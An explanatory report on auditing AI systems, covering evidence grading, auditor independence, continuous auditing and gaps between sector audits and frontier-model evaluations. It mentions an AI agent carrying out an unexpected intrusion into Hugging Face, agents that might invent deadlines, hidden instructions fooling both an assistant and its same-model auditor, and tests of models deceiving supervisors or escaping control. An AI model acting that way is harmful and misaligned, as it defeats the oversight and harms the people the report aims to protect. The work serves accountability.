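An auditor with full access to a company's logs may still be reading altered logs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades the evidence in audits of AI agents from 0 to 3, according to who could have falsified it. An agent's own account of its actions gets 0, and logs that the provider controls get 1. Logs get 2 if an outside witness holds a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes, and 3 if protected hardware produces them so that nobody can fabricate them. At the shop, the payment company's ledger is better evidence than the assistant's log, because the shop can't edit the ledger.

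A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at exactly its size limit. A secure fingerprint of a partly read page is evidence only about the part that was read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the observer left out and why.

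### Who does the audit

| | Internal | Commissioned | Regulator-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays | The company | The company, which hires an outside firm | A public authority |
| Independence | Weak, since the auditor's managers want the product to succeed | Moderate, since the firm wants to be hired again | Strong |
| Knowledge | Knows the system well and can start before launch | Has seen other companies' systems, but briefly | Can demand records by law, but may lack technical staff |
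| Cost | Staff time | A fee plus staff time | Public money, so it reaches few systems |

The term "third-party" doesn't always make these differences clear. Cen and Alur reserve it for auditors the company doesn't hire, such as regulators and journalists, but Kim and colleagues use it for anybody outside the team that builds and runs the system. So a customer who reads that a product has passed a third-party audit should find out who paid for the audit.

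Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the auditor's position from 0 to 3. A team that reviews its own work gets 0, a second team under the same management gets 1, and an outside firm that the company pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays it and it has an enforceable right of access. They add a third grade for how little the auditor's AI tools have in common with the system, and an audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. A respected outside firm that relies on the client's own logs would therefore get 1 overall. This rule is harsh, but it stops a company from advertising only its best grade.

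Audits can go deeper as the risk class rises. An internal check of outputs is enough for a tool that drafts product descriptions. The refund assistant handles customers' money, so it merits a commissioned audit with access to logs. For software that ranks job applicants, there is a strong case for an auditor whom the vendor didn't choose and who has access to the system's internals. EU law doesn't follow this pattern, because vendors of hiring software assess their own systems, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists the lack of mandatory external audits for all systems among the field's problems.

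Auditors also need to be competent. In aviation, third-party auditors must complete set training in quality management. By contrast, over half of the documents covered by *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* don't specify who the auditor is, and more than 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals.

### An audit modelled on accountancy

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts the audit of company accounts to AI. All six researchers worked for BABL AI, a firm that sells such audits. In their *criterion audit*, an independent outside auditor decides whether a system meets a law or standard. The criteria must be public, and auditors must have standard training and accreditation and publish at least part of the result.

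The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with a verdict on each criterion and an overall opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate showing whether it passed or failed.

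The company normally runs the tests itself, and the auditor judges how well it did so. Lam and colleagues argue that this protects independence, because auditors who run their own tests grade their own work. The arrangement also costs less when a company already has an internal audit team. But they accept that testing by the auditor may better prevent rubber-stamping. A sensible compromise is for the auditor to rerun a random sample of the company's tests, as in the example of the shop.

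They wrote 14 criteria for New York City's hiring law. Eight concern the impact ratios, including the choice of data and whether the company calculated statistical significance. Three require someone at the company to be accountable for bias, with defined duties and proof that they were carried out. Three concern a risk assessment. These last six criteria go beyond the city's rule, which requires only the ratios.

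The groups are meant to inform each other. Suppose the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor checking the ratios should then find out whether the company counted everyone the tool passed or only those on page one. If equal numbers of men and women apply, and the tool passes 100 of each but puts 35 men and 15 women on the first page, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 1 by the first count and 0.43 by the second.

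The extra criteria make the audit better but harder to sell. A company can look for an auditor who asks for less, which accountants call *opinion shopping*. Suppose a poor tool has a 20% chance of passing with any one auditor, and the auditors judge independently. A company that tries five auditors and publishes only the best result has a 67% chance of a pass. Lam and colleagues warn that strict independence rules become a business risk for a firm that adopts them alone. They draw on their own experience of these audits but don't report how many tools failed or improved.

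### A framework tried on two real systems

Kim and colleagues' assurance framework covers more of a system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after launch. The assessor identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. A chart shows who is responsible for what at each stage, so the assessor knows which questions to ask each person. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documentation.

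A scoring grid then rates each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, once for the process and once for the outcome. For example, on whether the system fits the way the organisation works, a team is lagging on process if it never considered how staff do the job today, and the system is lagging on outcome if the old method is better than the AI on every relevant point. The description of the next level up also serves as a recommendation.

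The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

- The assessor had too little access to judge it.
- It falls short of basic industry expectations.
- It meets basic expectations, but there is no evidence of best practice.
- It meets best practice.

The pilots exposed problems that a test of the model would have missed. At the private company, four interviewees described a tool for tagging business documents. Leaders had pushed for it to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The team hadn't properly consulted the intended users, who responded poorly to it in testing, and the company never deployed it. At the public agency, an end user wanted to know how the housing tool affected people in need, but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and one interviewee struggled to recall decisions made long before.

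Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can afford only one assessment, it may gain most from an early one. This makes sense for the tagging tool, since a few interviews about whether anyone wanted it could have saved the cost of building it. But an early assessment can't replace a later one for a system that is already rejecting applicants or paying refunds.

Six experts, mostly from large financial and car companies, generally found the framework comprehensive and easy to learn, but they also had doubts. One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. Another thought the framework too general, and three worried that differences in assessors' skill and judgment would cause errors. A housing worker doubted that people who need housing would understand the questions, though the framework is supposed to include them.

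The pilots tested only part of the method. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so an engagement like theirs would seem to deserve the lowest grade because it had too little access. They had also used the first pilot to refine the framework. A centre sponsored by PwC, which tests AI products for clients, partly funded the work. The results show that structured interviews can find organisational problems, but not that two assessors would give the same system the same grade or that systems improve afterwards.

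### A report that someone can use

The payment company will probably read only a few pages, and it has to decide whether to allow refunds of £500. For that purpose, the summary might read:

> From 2 to 13 March the auditor tested version 4 of the assistant with the current model, prompt and returns policy. In 3,000 attempts it never paid more than £500 without an employee's involvement. It refused 7% of deserving customers, more than the 5% the criterion allows. The auditor tested only messages in English. The head of customer service has accepted this gap until 30 September, and employees will answer messages in other languages until then.

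If the shop changes the model in April, the payment company can see that the result no longer describes the product. The named manager also matters. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) requires each system to have a named risk owner with the authority to spend money on reducing a risk or to accept it. It also requires the company to record who that person is alongside the system's status.

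Lam and colleagues would add the auditor's independence statement, a summary of the work and the level of assurance. In accountancy, *reasonable assurance* lets the auditor state that something complies, while *limited assurance*, which takes less work, lets the auditor say only that they found no sign of noncompliance. Accountants can also issue a *disclaimer of opinion*, explaining why they can't reach a judgment. Someone auditing an AI system without access to its logs needs the same option, because otherwise they will be under pressure to write "no problems found".

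Confidentiality can keep the most useful findings out of an audit report. Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may have to keep trade secrets, but they want the confidentiality agreement to be public so readers know what the auditor couldn't disclose.

### When to repeat the audit

Laws differ on when an audit must be repeated. New York City requires a new bias audit every year, and the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. A yearly audit can miss months of bad results after an update, and a rule based only on software changes can miss a change in the customers, such as a new kind of fraud against the refund assistant. The shop should use both triggers and also repeat the audit after events such as a jump in complaints.

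In January 2026 ETSI, one of the three official European standards bodies, published TS 104 008, a method for checking AI systems continuously. This is the specification that requires named risk owners. ETSI (2026) argued in its announcement that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that keep changing.

A company first gathers all the requirements that apply to its system, then turns them into measures, thresholds and automatic tests. It must justify each threshold by the system's use and risk class. Scheduled reviews, updates, drifting data or security problems trigger an assessment cycle. Software collects evidence such as logs and test results, compares the measurements with the thresholds, and reports the system as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. If the company fixes a problem, the next cycle checks the repair.

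One of ETSI's examples is an assistant that summarises customer support tickets and might copy personal details into its summaries or logs. Automatic checks suit this risk well because software can search each new summary for email addresses and phone numbers.

The alarm threshold for repeated checks should balance false alarms against slow detection. Suppose the shop checks 200 of the refund assistant's answers every week, and 2% are normally wrong. If it raises an alarm at nine or more errors, it will get about one false alarm a year. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the alarm has about a 41% chance of sounding each week, so the shop will notice after two or three weeks on average. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner, but staff would have to investigate more false alarms.

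The company can review the results itself, give them to an outside assessor, or use them to support a certificate. In the most automated version, a certification body's software reads the evidence as it arrives and can renew or revoke the certificate. The specification also lets a company include a supplier's results, so the shop could include the model developer's status, though a pass for the model is weak evidence about how the shop handles refunds.

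ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't require this method. The method's main weakness is that the company being audited chooses the measures, supplies the evidence and runs the system that collects it. Stakeholders are supposed to review and approve the measures at the start, and an outside assessor may also have to accept them, but in a self-assessment the company judges its own results. The specification also excludes a risk from the assessment once the company has accepted it. A system could therefore be rated fully compliant because the company accepted its most serious risk, so the compliance status should always appear beside the list of accepted risks. Automatic checks repeat only the tests that somebody wrote, so the shop still needs people to look for new kinds of failure.

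### When the auditor is an AI

Audit teams have begun to use AI agents to check every transaction instead of a sample. An agent could compare each refund with its order, the customer's message and the returns policy, which would be impractical for a human auditor.

If the refund assistant and its auditor run on the same model, they may share blind spots, so a hidden instruction that fools the assistant may also fool the auditor. Suppose each misses 20% of faults, and nine-tenths of those misses come from a shared weakness. If their errors were independent, 4% of faults would get past both. With the shared weakness, about 18% do, and adding more auditors built on the same model can't reduce that figure. Ghanem and Al-Bander take this calculation from reliability engineering, where engineers use it for safety components that fail together.

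They also estimate how many independent opinions a panel provides by dividing the number of auditors by the design effect, the same correction used for similar test calls. If the correlation between the auditors' mistakes is 0.5, even an unlimited panel provides only two independent opinions. Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44.

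They estimate that a conventional internal audit of an agent, using a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The estimate comes from a model with assumed inputs, including a 60% chance that the internal team reports what it finds, and nobody has measured the rate in real audits. It is plausible that such audits miss most detectable faults, but a buyer shouldn't treat 5.9% as a forecast.

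A buyer can measure a particular service by planting 100 known faults among thousands of ordinary refunds, then counting how many faults the service finds and how many good refunds it flags. Having people recheck the most important findings reduces the shared weakness but doesn't remove it, because people and AI may still miss the same hard cases, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out.

### Who should audit the auditors?

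An auditor chosen and paid by its client has a conflict of interest that better methods don't remove. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes an alternative in which a regulator or accreditation body picks the auditor, or a central fund pays. An oversight board could also make companies change auditors regularly, discipline bad auditors and stop them from selling other services to the same clients. This board would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest testing audit quality by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

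Manheim and colleagues want an AI Audit Standards Board, with members from industry, government and the public, that would keep updating the rules for audits. They argue that one-off standards go out of date too quickly and that a growing number of inconsistent standards fragments effort and weakens accountability. The board would set extra requirements based on how a model is used. These would be stricter for a model that designs dental implants than for one that designs car parts, and lightest for one that makes content for online games.

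A standards board would work on the tools and measures for testing AI, and could leave certification to the existing bodies. One objection to such a board comes from Kuch and Kirmes, who argue in *AI Certification* that existing international standards largely supply the procedures for certifying AI products. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which gives them both expertise and an interest in the current system. But they also acknowledge that the tools and measures for testing AI are still in development.

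Another objection is that industry would capture the board, since companies have the most staff to send and the most to gain. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board wouldn't solve this problem by itself, and claim only that its open work would better show everyone whether audits were making progress. The proposal would be stronger with limits on industry votes and funding that doesn't depend on the audited companies, but they leave funding and governance to a future coalition. They also hope that one international board would reduce bureaucracy, though it could equally become one more body for companies to satisfy unless regulators agree to rely on its standards.

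A harder disagreement is about what an audit is for. Lam and colleagues want a verdict, so that readers know how to act. Manheim and colleagues mostly want auditors to establish facts and leave requirements to lawmakers, although elsewhere they also want standards groups to set tests that a model must pass before release. An audit of a narrow application can serve both aims if its report gives the measurements as well as the verdict. The payment company could then reject the refund assistant for wrongly refusing 7% of deserving customers, while another buyer, whose employees review every refusal, could accept the same error rate.

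## How coverage compares with evaluations of frontier models

An auditor examining the payment company's refund assistant would have no reason to test whether the model inside it could help someone make a biological weapon. The model's developer has probably tested for that. Developers evaluate frontier models on many kinds of task, such as programming, research and long chains of actions. They also test safety, including whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether it deceives the people supervising it.

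### The four risks in the EU Code of Practice

In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice explains how, and a provider that follows it can presume that it meets the matching requirements of the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the code's two tracks. On one, a provider looks for any systemic risk that its own model's capabilities could create. On the other, it must always assess four named risks:

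- *weapons*: the model helps people cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- *cyber offence*: the model helps people carry out large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems
- *loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- *harmful manipulation*: the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

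Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules behind the code. Four weeks later it sent its first formal requests for information, some about independent outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, the EU can fine a company under the Act over its frontier evaluations, but not over an untested CV ranker.

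### What the coverage studies counted

Several groups have tried to measure how much existing tests cover. A 2025 mapping sorted 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the capability or tendency each one tests. A language model did the sorting, after experts labelled about 600 questions to check it. About 105,000 questions tested whether a model makes things up, and about 56,000 tested for bias. Only 31 concerned offensive cyber skills and 17 weapons. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or doing AI research, which are all central to loss of control.

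The large question counts overstate coverage. Most of the questions about making things up came from a single exam-style benchmark, where any wrong answer counted as making something up. The mapping also assigned 88% of all questions to harmful manipulation because it treated making things up and bias as parts of that risk, but only 642 questions dealt with persuading or deceiving anyone. Some labels are also doubtful. The sorting model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in a very hard academic exam as tests of a tendency towards harmful deployment.

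The zeros apply only to the benchmarks the researchers chose, which are ones that developers often cite, and not to the dedicated tests that developers run for dangerous capabilities. To find out whether its model can break into a network, a company will usually give it a practice network to attack, then describe the result in a *system card*, the document it publishes about a model's abilities and risks. A count of exam questions excludes such tests, but it shows what the popular benchmarks leave out, which is useful to know if somebody offers a high score on them as evidence of safety.

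*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that carried them out and to those organisations' funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or a little over two per card. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate. The mapping includes only what companies and funders disclose, and it counts a quick check the same as a long study. Still, dedicated tests clearly exist, though outsiders can verify few of them.

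#### Public tests for the four risks

Public benchmarks for the four risks have also become easier to find. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 test items from 19 of these benchmarks and ran the items on 18 models. They scored only altered versions, because models may have seen the published wording during training. They changed each item in four ways, such as rewording it, and also placed the request in a simulated workplace with documents, earlier conversation and pressure to finish a task.

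Scores were 14 to 37 points below the average when only a model's worst result on each item counted. A model with a good average can therefore still have weak spots, but part of the drop would occur even if no version of an item were harder than another. For example, a model that has an independent 90% chance of passing each of five versions will pass all five only 59% of the time, which lowers its score by 31 points. In a human check, 83% of the altered items still tested the original harm, so about one in six may have tested something else. Altered items about manipulation were the least likely to test the original harm.

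The dashboard also lets users treat capability as a source of risk. If *s* is the model's safety score, *c* its capability score and *w* the weight the user gives to capability, the combined score is:

*s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Frontier evaluators have a reason to lower a model's safety score as its capability rises, because a model that could plan an attack is a risk even if it normally refuses. For example, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 if capability has no weight, 57 if the two count equally, and 40 if only capability counts. Narrow audits have no equivalent adjustment, because a CV ranker doesn't become more dangerous by getting better at ranking CVs.

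Emmerson and colleagues don't present the scores as a full measure of systemic risk or legal compliance, but readers may miss this. Of the 21 people who tried the dashboard and filled in a questionnaire, 20 felt they understood what a score represents, but only 10 felt they understood what it leaves out.

#### Social harms in developers' reports

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* covers harms closer to those in hiring or medical audits. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They scored the detail on seven topics, including bias, unequal performance and privacy, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

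The real gap is probably smaller. The researchers searched for outside work on each topic, so the sources they found were likely to cover it, while a developer's release report could score 0 on every topic it didn't mention. They also graded how much each source disclosed, not the quality of the test. These methods don't explain the trend within companies as easily. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. In one of ten interviews, an employee of a for-profit developer said that such evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures or are legally required.

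So a vendor that builds a CV ranker on one of these models can't assume that the developer has tested for bias. The vendor would have to read the developer's report and quite possibly run the test itself.

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), the oldest of these reviews, examined more than 200 safety evaluations. Few of them covered images, audio or video, and some risks had no evaluation at all. Most of the evaluations also tested the model without considering where people would use it, which the researchers call a "context gap". More questions about weapons or bias would not close that gap, because it concerns where the model is used, and a general-purpose model has no single setting.

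### Who tests for which harm

The table combines these studies with the audits of hiring, medicine and language-model products. The ratings are judgments about typical practice, not measurements.

| Harm | Audits of narrow applications | Evaluations of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal selection of job applicants | Partly. Some laws require counts by group, but much of the data is missing | Barely. General bias questions involve no real jobs or applicants |
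| Clinical error | Well in the best studies, which few products get | Partly. Exam scores are a poor guide to results with patients |
| Wrong answers about a company's own rules | Well, if testers use the company's documents | Not at all |
| Leaked personal data | Partly. Testers plant details in one product, but leaks between customers are harder to test | Partly. Developers report little about privacy |
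| The same error at many employers | Barely. Each audit usually covers one employer or a pooled average | Barely. Developers rarely see what happened to applicants |
| Unauthorised actions by an agent inside a product | Partly, if testers check the accounts afterwards | Partly, in simulated workplaces |
| Help with cyberattacks | Barely | Fairly well, but mostly by the developers themselves |
| Help with weapons | Not at all | Fairly well, but mostly by the developers themselves |
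| Manipulation of whole populations | Not at all | Weakly. The tests are the least settled of the four |
| Loss of control | Not at all | Partly. Dedicated tests exist, but the popular benchmarks omit the central capabilities |

Neither kind of evaluation does well in the middle rows, where the harm depends both on a widely shared model and on what happens in particular workplaces.

### What sector audits miss

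Sector audits are designed around a system's intended use, so auditors have no reason to test for dangerous capabilities. Leaving these tests out is often sensible. A hospital gains little by checking whether its colonoscopy tool can answer dangerous chemistry questions, since anyone who wants to misuse the underlying model can access it more easily elsewhere. The gap is more serious when a product gives people a new way to reach the model, such as a public chatbot with weak filters, or when the company's fine-tuning has removed some of the developer's safeguards.

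Audits can also miss uses outside the stated purpose. They should cover foreseeable misuse, but auditors may not anticipate every case, and some misuse may begin only after the audit. For example, a bank manager might start ranking employees by their call notes a year later.

#### The same mistake at many employers

Many employers lease hiring software from the same few vendors. If ten employers each reject 60% of applicants and decide independently, a person who applies to all ten has about a 0.6% chance of ten rejections. If all ten rely on the same score, the chance is 60%. Every employer could have a perfect impact ratio in both cases, because the ratio compares groups at one employer and doesn't measure how often the same person is rejected by several.

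*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. In the same data, 25.87% of Black applicants' applications and 14.74% of Asian applicants' went to positions where the software had an adverse impact on their group under US standards.

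A shared algorithm is a more likely explanation for repeated rejections than some applicants being weaker candidates, although the evidence can't rule out every difference between the two sets of jobs compared. The researchers compared their results with hiring data in which employers did not share an algorithm, and there the chance model predicted the outcomes accurately, according to DirectEmployers (2026). Bommasani and colleagues conclude that applicants would have to apply widely to be sure that a human considers them.

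Pooling also hides some of the harm to groups. Fortune (2026) reports that combining individual positions into occupation groups masked the adverse impact. Suppose an employer uses a tool to fill two jobs. For the first, the tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.60. For the second, it selects 30 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants. Across both jobs, it selects 80 of 200 applicants from each group, a ratio of 1.00, although it put one group at a disadvantage for each job. New York's rule lets employers pool their records, so an audit there can contain this kind of average.

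A frontier evaluation is unlikely to fill the gap. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) reproduces, covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Repeated unfair rejections are unlikely to qualify, because a much simpler model can reject the same person everywhere. They do seem to fit two other parts of the definition, that a systemic risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain" and may concern fundamental rights.

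The study covers one vendor's algorithms, not products from different vendors built on the same language model. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies are now building hiring tools with language models and agents. If competing vendors all choose the same model, changing vendor might not help the applicant, but the study does not estimate that effect.

The vendor has data from many employers, so it could check for repeated rejections fairly easily. It could give each applicant a code, count how many were rejected everywhere they applied, and compare that number with what independent decisions would produce. It could also check what those applicants have in common, such as a CV layout that the software can't read. A regulator would probably have to require this, since no single employer has the data and the vendor has little reason to publish the results.

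### What frontier evaluations miss

A developer's tests miss the users, data and consequences of a particular workplace. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* covers only models without a fixed use, partly because developers often don't know the settings where others use their models. A developer that measures how often its model misreads a table still can't know that one hospital's laboratory reports polyp sizes in centimetres while another uses millimetres.

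The code partly closes this gap. It requires evaluations to have *external validity*, meaning that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can show this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. The developer must also be able to describe how companies build the model into other systems, but only as far as it knows. This limit is reasonable, because a developer can't inspect thousands of customers' products, but it leaves out the products the developer doesn't know about.

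Frontier evaluations also seldom measure how well people do when they use a model. Results for the medical chatbots were much worse when people used them. On dangerous tasks, results could instead be better with people involved, since a model that fails an exam question might still be useful to somebody with some training. Evaluators need to include people in the test to find out.

### Agents inside products

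Suppose the shop lets its refund assistant reorder stock and email suppliers. The developer has tested the model in simulated offices, and the shop's auditor has confirmed that the payment program enforces the refund limit. Neither has tested whether the assistant would accept a bad price from a supplier's AI agent, or invent a deadline to get a discount. These faults come from combining the model's general ability to act with the shop's particular permissions and contacts.

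The 2025 mapping of six benchmarks found no questions about models colluding with each other or failing to coordinate. Galdon Clavell and colleagues gave agents a separate category in their taxonomy because the main regulations were written before agents appeared.

In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which Soares describes as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. Hugging Face wasn't a user of the agent, so an audit that considered only the agent's users and assigned job would have left it out. Auditors of agents therefore need to include the outside systems and people that an agent can reach.

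Responsibility is also divided in the EU, where the AI Office would supervise the model behind the shop's assistant and a national authority would normally supervise the assistant itself. Each could treat a failure as the other's problem. However, the AI Office has opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models to report suspected violations by the models' providers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

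### Is a narrow system easier to evaluate?

These differences may be due to narrow systems having bounded inputs, which makes them easier to evaluate. A credit-scoring model might take 12 numbers, each within a known range. Its tester can define the population of borrowers, sample it and compare the model's predictions with repayments. Nobody can define the population of requests people will make of a general-purpose model.

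*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and mainly address narrow systems. Those standards start from an intended use. Evaluators of a frontier model also have to anticipate misuse, and the frameworks for doing so are immature because the model's abilities change with the prompt, the tools and the software around it. The paper adds that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios.

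But a narrow intended use doesn't limit the inputs a system receives. A customer can type anything into the refund assistant, and a driverless taxi can encounter almost anything on a public road.

Claims in narrow audits also need more evidence. A frontier evaluator may need only a handful of attempts to show that a model can break into a network, since one success on a practice network is enough. An auditor needs thousands of calls without an error to show that a bank's assistant rarely gives the wrong fee. The frontier evaluator loses this advantage if the attempts fail, because a better prompt or tool might have succeeded.

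A narrow purpose therefore makes the question easier to state, but the difficulty of answering it depends on the system. Testing a CV parser takes a few hundred files and an afternoon or two, while even a large randomised trial didn't settle whether the Kenyan clinics' assistant helped patients.

### Auditing frontier developers

Frontier developers choose, run and report most of their own tests, an arrangement that hiring and medical regulators have spent years trying to improve. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed *frontier AI auditing*, in which outside experts with secure access to confidential information would check developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices against standards.

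The proposal covers four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, including errors that harm a user
- theft of models or users' data
- social effects, such as addiction to AI

This is wider than the code's four named risks. The second kind overlaps with sector audits, since Brundage and colleagues include false medical information among the failures that developers must prevent. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside the company before it goes on sale.

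Brundage and colleagues also propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The researchers recommend AAL-1, roughly the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. They don't think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet.

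Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have a stake in it. Still, outside scrutiny is plainly thin, and the authors recognise the dangers of auditors depending on the firms they examine. They call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for companies and researchers to explore payment methods that reduce this dependence. The larger difficulty is finding enough auditors. The two outside evaluations per system card already come from a small group, and an AAL-2 audit would demand much more of that group.

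#### What frontier auditors could borrow

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires developers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Banks divide responsibility for risk in a similar way, and the study notes that these rules reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries.

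Sector auditors have more to offer in measurement. The code requires a developer to report a serious incident within two days if its model is involved in major disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health or an infringement of fundamental rights. The report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in it, but it doesn't have to include how much people were using the model. Without that figure nobody can calculate an incident rate, which was also the problem when driverless car companies kept their mileage private. A developer could report the number of conversations or agent tasks alongside its incidents.

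Frontier evaluators could also use randomised trials more often. To find out whether a model makes a difficult task possible for beginners, they could give the model to some beginners and only the internet to the rest, as the British study of medical chatbots did. A trial would cost far more than a set of questions, so it makes sense to reserve trials for models that do well on the questions.

Approving planned changes in advance, as the FDA does, would suit models that developers update every few months. An auditor and a developer could agree which updates need only a fixed set of tests and which would invalidate the old audit. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true, and an agreed list of changes would make it clearer when that has happened.

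#### What sector auditors could borrow

Frontier evaluators try hard to bring out the worst that a model can do, which the code calls *elicitation*. Many sector auditors test a product only as customers normally use it. This is the right way to estimate an error rate, but a refund assistant that resists 600 clumsy attacks may fail against the first skilled one. Sector auditors could also reword their test cases and put them into realistic conversations, as Emmerson and colleagues did, if someone checks that each altered case still tests the same thing.

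The code requires more independence than most commissioned audits have in practice. An independent outside evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. If regulators applied this standard to hiring audits, a firm that earned most of its income from one vendor could hardly qualify. Frontier practice doesn't yet meet the standard either, given who funds some of the outside evaluators.

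*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, recommends reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend to use in high-risk fields. Under the second condition, a model below the threshold but sold for hiring or medicine would be tested more closely before anyone built a product on it. The developer's results would then be more relevant to the product's auditor, who would still need to argue that they apply to the product.

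The code also requires developers to make it easier for users and for companies that build on their models to report serious incidents. If the colonoscopy tool started misreading polyp sizes after a model update, the hospital could warn the developer, and other hospitals might learn of the fault before it harmed their patients. This works only if the hospital knows which model and version its tool was running that day, so an auditor of any product built on someone else's model should check that the logs record both.
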